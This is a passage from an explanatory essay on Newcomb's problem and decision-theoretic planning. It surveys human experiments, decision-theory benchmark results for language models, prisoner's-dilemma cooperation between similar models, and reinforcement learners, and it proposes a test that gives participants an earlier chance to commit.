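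V(one box) = 3R

V(both boxes) = R + 4(1 − R) = 4 − 3R,

so an EDT agent takes one box only if R is above two thirds. In the second study, participants estimated on average that the AI would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100. At 62 per cent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so an EDT agent with the average belief would take both boxes. Some participants must have given higher estimates, but one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the AI was.

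Naito and Shirado infer that belief in the AI doesn't fully explain one-boxing. They suggest that one-boxers also tend to act as they expect to act, which they call internal coherence. This sounds a little like resolute choice, but they infer it from the pattern of answers, and expecting to do something is different from having planned to do it because the plan was best.

The second study contains a hint about planning. Participants read the instructions, and one group then exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that played the predictor and asked about their purchases, their attitude to luck and their regrets. Like the agent who hears about Newcomb's problem on Monday, they could have decided to become one-boxers before the chatbot examined them. If many people were resolute CDT agents, we would expect more one-boxing in this group than among people who were not examined. In fact, 42 per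 cent of the group one-boxed, compared with 45 per cent of those who had no conversation. This is weak evidence, however, because nobody asked the participants to make a plan, and the conversation did not make the AI seem noticeably more accurate.

People who took one box always lost a dollar by doing so, because the contents did not depend on their choice. They would have received $3 instead of $4 if the AI had always filled Box B, and nothing instead of $1 if it had always left the box empty. Naito and Shirado put the loss across all participants who faced the AI at between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of earnings, depending on what the AI "predicted". These figures are not evidence that one-boxing is a mistake against a good predictor, because the experiment did not include one.

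According to Neal, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life examples of Newcomb's problem and found that none qualified. The imagined situations in the third study are further candidates. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere. She must then decide whether to accept another interview. Participants made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction and in 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. These choices did not affect their pay, and someone who turns down an interview may also be thinking of loyalty or good manners.

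The fourth study had 201 people play five rounds, with feedback after each. For half of them the AI always predicted one-boxing, and for the rest it always predicted two-boxing. In the second group one-boxing declined over the rounds, but 30.6 per cent still took one box in the last round, twice the rate with the random generator in the second study. Repetition does not make the task a test of resolve, because participants did not know that the AI's predictions were fixed. A CDT agent might have given up a dollar early on in the hope that the AI would then predict one-boxing and fill the box in later rounds.

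### Questions for language models

For language models, the main evidence comes from a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three colleagues published in 2024. The current version, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 test attitude, such as whether the model itself would advise taking one box.

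*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in their first results, the dataset's creators found that more capable models tended to favour EDT over CDT. Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

A preference for EDT is weak evidence of how an agent treats plans, because EDT agents can be myopic, sophisticated or resolute. The most relevant questions are those on which ordinary EDT differs from theories that recommend following the best earlier policy. Cooper looked at the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and set aside 16 that did not measure attitude cleanly. On 13 of the remaining 17, she judged that ordinary EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer. Ordinary EDT differed from both of the others on only two. Most of the model's departures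 from EDT therefore did not concern whether to act on an earlier policy.

The questions that Cooper set aside show how hard attitudes are to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer in the scoring, but a committed follower of EDT might also think that no warning is necessary.

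Some models name a decision theory when asked. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 trials. An agent that followed FDT would leave the $1,000 even when it could see that the other box was full, and it would not need to have planned this beforehand. But naming a theory is easier than applying it, and a model gives up no money by naming FDT in answer to a question.

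Models may also be repeating what they have read. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll in which all the major models took one box, offers this as one explanation. People who discuss decision theory online, especially on LessWrong, may favour one-boxing more than philosophers do, and models learn from their writing. If so, agreement among models is not independent support for one-boxing.

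Training can change these attitudes too. In the study of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, researchers trained the model in environments resembling a prisoner's dilemma between copies. After training, 24 of its answers to the 130 attitude questions moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. A model's attitude may therefore reflect which games its developers happened to train it on.

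In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be averse to risk. Their checks for side effects included DTBench and a test of one-boxing. The side effect they found in all four models was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which can make later choices conflict with earlier plans. This finding does not show whether a model foresees such a conflict or how it would respond.

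### Should Alice wear a sleep mask?

One of the capability questions does require foresight. In the shortened form that Kundu and colleagues quote, Alice is about to enter a room where a predictor will present her with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The task is to decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask, and the possible answers are yes, no and not enough information.

The answer depends on which theory Alice follows and on how she plans. Suppose the mask costs $20 and the predictor foresees whether she will wear it, with 99 per cent accuracy either way. We can work backward from the moment she takes the boxes.

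If Alice follows EDT, the mask works like the fee for not looking in Wells's Viewcomb. Without it, she will see what the boxes hold and take both, which is worth $11,000 to her beforehand. With it, she will take one box, which is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 − $20 = $989,980.

She should therefore buy the mask, but she also has to consider whether she will keep it on. Once inside, she could lift it and look, but she knows that she would then take both boxes and an accurate predictor would have foreseen this. Lifting the mask would be bad news about the contents, so she leaves it on until she has chosen.

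If Alice follows CDT, she will take both boxes with or without the mask. Unlike the deposit of $1,001, the mask changes only what she knows, not which act is better, so it is useless to her even if she buys it before the prediction.

Now suppose Alice is resolute and hears about the problem before the prediction. She can keep to the $990,010 plan with her eyes open, so she doesn't need a mask.

| How Alice chooses | Buys the mask | What she takes | Expected result |
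|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic EDT | No | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated EDT | Yes | One box | $989,980 |
| Resolute EDT | No | One box if it is full | $990,010 |
| Myopic or sophisticated CDT | No | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Resolute CDT | No | One box if it is full | $990,010 |

"Yes" is the right answer only for a sophisticated EDT agent. If a question describes Alice only as an EDT agent, counting "yes" as correct assumes that she is also a sophisticated planner. "No" is right for every other agent in the table, but for different reasons, so a model's "no" would reveal little unless the model explained its answer.

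The question tests something that one-boxing questions leave out, because a model must predict what Alice will do later and use that prediction to decide what she does now. But a correct answer shows only that the model can carry out backward induction for somebody else, not that it would buy the mask in her place. The same problem would be a much better test of how the model plans if it were posed as the model's own choice, with a price attached.

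### Cooperation between similar models

In an August 2026 paper, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The experimenters told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times.

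A CDT agent defects whatever the score, because its choice does not influence the other player. Under EDT the answer depends on what a similarity of, say, 70 per cent means. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Most models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. In that case,

V(cooperate) = 2s

V(defect) = s + (1 − s) = 1,

and cooperating is better when s is above one half. A few assumed that a player who did not match would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, and s has to be above three quarters.

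When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the instructions gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of samples at a score of 80 per cent but went back to defecting as the score rose further, which fits neither theory.

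In their written reasoning, models mostly appealed to their own points and hardly ever to the welfare of both players. As the score rose, they more often argued that similar reasoners would make the same choice. This looks like EDT, but other results count against that interpretation. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which is no evidence of how anyone will choose. Only two models treated such scores as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Three of the original nine also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The word "similar" seems to have encouraged some models to cooperate whether or not it was informative.

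Models also played each other using similarity scores that the experimenters had measured. Players average 1 point if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. They averaged 1.43 when the scores were based on agreement on decision-theory questions, and 1.02 when the scores were based on expert-level academic questions, on which the models agreed much less.

None of these experiments distinguishes sophisticated from resolute choice, because each player makes one decision and has no earlier plan to keep. Kundu and colleagues suggest sequential games for future work.

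### Reinforcement learners

Other systems learn from rewards instead of text. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that James Bell and three co-authors proved in 2021. Learners that estimate the value of each act from past rewards can settle only on ratifiable policies when a predictor responds to their policy, and sometimes they never settle on the best one.

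Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the transparent box always holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The predictor knows the learner's general policy but not each individual act. A learner that nearly always takes only the opaque box usually gets $10. When it occasionally takes both, it gets $11, because its policy has hardly changed. It learns that taking both pays more and does so more often. The predictor then comes to expect two-boxing and stops filling the opaque box. The learner now gets $1 for taking both and nothing for taking only the opaque box, so it has no reason to switch back and ends up with $1 a round instead of $10.

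The learner behaves like a CDT agent although nobody programmed CDT into it. This result depends on the predictor not foreseeing the learner's occasional experiments. If the predictor foresaw them with 99 per cent accuracy, the learner would average $9.90 when it took one box and $1.10 when it took both, so it would learn to take one. The same mechanism might help to explain Kimi's move towards CDT. If two copies share a policy but their individual acts vary at random, a copy that happens to defect does better than one that happens to cooperate, so training reinforces defection.

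Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of agent, based on a theory called infra-Bayesianism. The agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable hypothesis. In their version of Newcomb's problem, also with $1 and $10, taking one box earns 10R dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. The agent takes one box only when R is above 0.55, the point where the two averages are equal, so it gets the highest average reward at every level of accuracy.

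They present this as an advantage over CDT, but the test does not clearly show one. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. It chooses a whole policy, which the predictor then reads, and its act follows from that policy. This amounts to making a binding plan before the prediction, and a CDT agent who could do that would take one box too. The agent can never reconsider after the prediction, which is when sophisticated and resolute agents choose differently.

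The theory's updating rule bears more directly on plans, because it is meant to make the agent's later rankings agree with its earlier ones. When an ordinary Bayesian agent learns that something did not happen, it drops that possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent still adds what its policy would have earned there to the policy's value. In Nesov's coin game, an agent that had seen tails would still count 0.5 × $10,000 in favour of paying and only 0.5 × $100 against it, so it would hand over the money. The Newcomb experiment does not test this rule, because the agent observes nothing before it acts.

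### A test with an earlier choice

An experiment on people could separate the types with two changes to Naito and Shirado's design. It would let some participants bind themselves before the prediction and tell others about the boxes only after it has been made. It would also need a predictor that really does better than chance.

Suppose that Box A holds $1 and Box B $10 or nothing, and that participants believe the predictor is 62 per cent accurate. Before the prediction, a plan to take one box is worth $6.20 and a plan to take both is worth $4.80. A participant who expects to take both should therefore pay up to $1.40 for a lock on Box A. If the lock costs 50 cents, the theories predict:

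| Participant | Told before the prediction | Told only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic CDT | Refuses the lock, takes both | Takes both |
| Sophisticated CDT | Buys the lock, takes one | Takes both |
| Resolute CDT | Refuses the lock, takes one | Takes both |
| EDT of any kind | Refuses the lock, takes one | Takes one |

Only sophisticated CDT agents would buy the lock. Resolute CDT agents and EDT agents both take one box if they hear about the problem early, but only EDT agents do so if they hear about it late. Testing the same person in both conditions would reveal the design, so an experimenter would have to compare separate groups.

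Language models remove this obstacle, because an experimenter can start the same model afresh in each condition. The experimenter could also create a real predictor by running the model many times on the same instructions beforehand. It is harder to give the model something to lose by keeping its plan, since points in a game may mean nothing to it.
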